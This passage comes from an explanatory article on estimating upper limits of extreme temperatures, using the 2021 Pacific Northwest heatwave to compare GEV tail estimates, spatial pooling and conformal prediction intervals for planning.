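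Even with pooling, the full model gave 51 events a best estimate of zero probability in both the pre-industrial and the present-day climate, compared with 406 for the simplest model. The best estimate of the upper limit exceeded only half of the events in Australia, compared with 94% in eastern North America. At every station in the Pacific Northwest, the upper end of the 95% interval for the limit was at least as high as the 2021 temperature. But the heatwave was centred in British Columbia, and Zhang and colleagues had no suitable Canadian data.

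Pooling also adds the assumption that the tail varies smoothly from place to place. A station in an unusual valley may therefore get an upper limit that fits its neighbours better than it fits the station itself.

### An infinite interval or a wrong one

A forecaster could instead have applied standard conformal prediction to the 71 annual maxima, after adjusting them for warming. The lowest miss rate that gives a finite interval is 1 in 72, and at that rate the upper limit is the largest adjusted value on record. The 2021 temperature would almost certainly have exceeded that limit, but such a limit should fail about once in 72 years.

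At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the conformal interval is infinite, so a hospital or a power company cannot use it for planning. In the example above, the GEV with ξ = −0.4 gives a 1,000-year level of 35.0 °C, a precise figure that would have left them unprepared. If these are the only two choices, the infinite interval is safer because it shows that 71 years of data are not enough to determine a limit at that miss rate.

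A finite limit that accounts for the uncertainty in ξ would be more useful than either. When Philip and colleagues included 2021, their 95% interval for ξ ran from −0.5 to 0.0. In the example, ξ = 0 gives a 1,000-year level of 42.7 °C, which covers the 2021 temperature. If the true ξ were −0.2, the correct level would be 37.4 °C, so using ξ = 0 could mean preparing for more than 5 °C of extra heat. That may be too expensive for some uses, but a city deciding how many cooling centres to plan for could reasonably accept it.

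The choice matters mainly for plans made years ahead. Weather centres predicted the 2021 temperatures well several days in advance. The width of a conformal interval for the next day's temperature would depend on the errors in those forecasts, which need not have been extreme even though the heat was.
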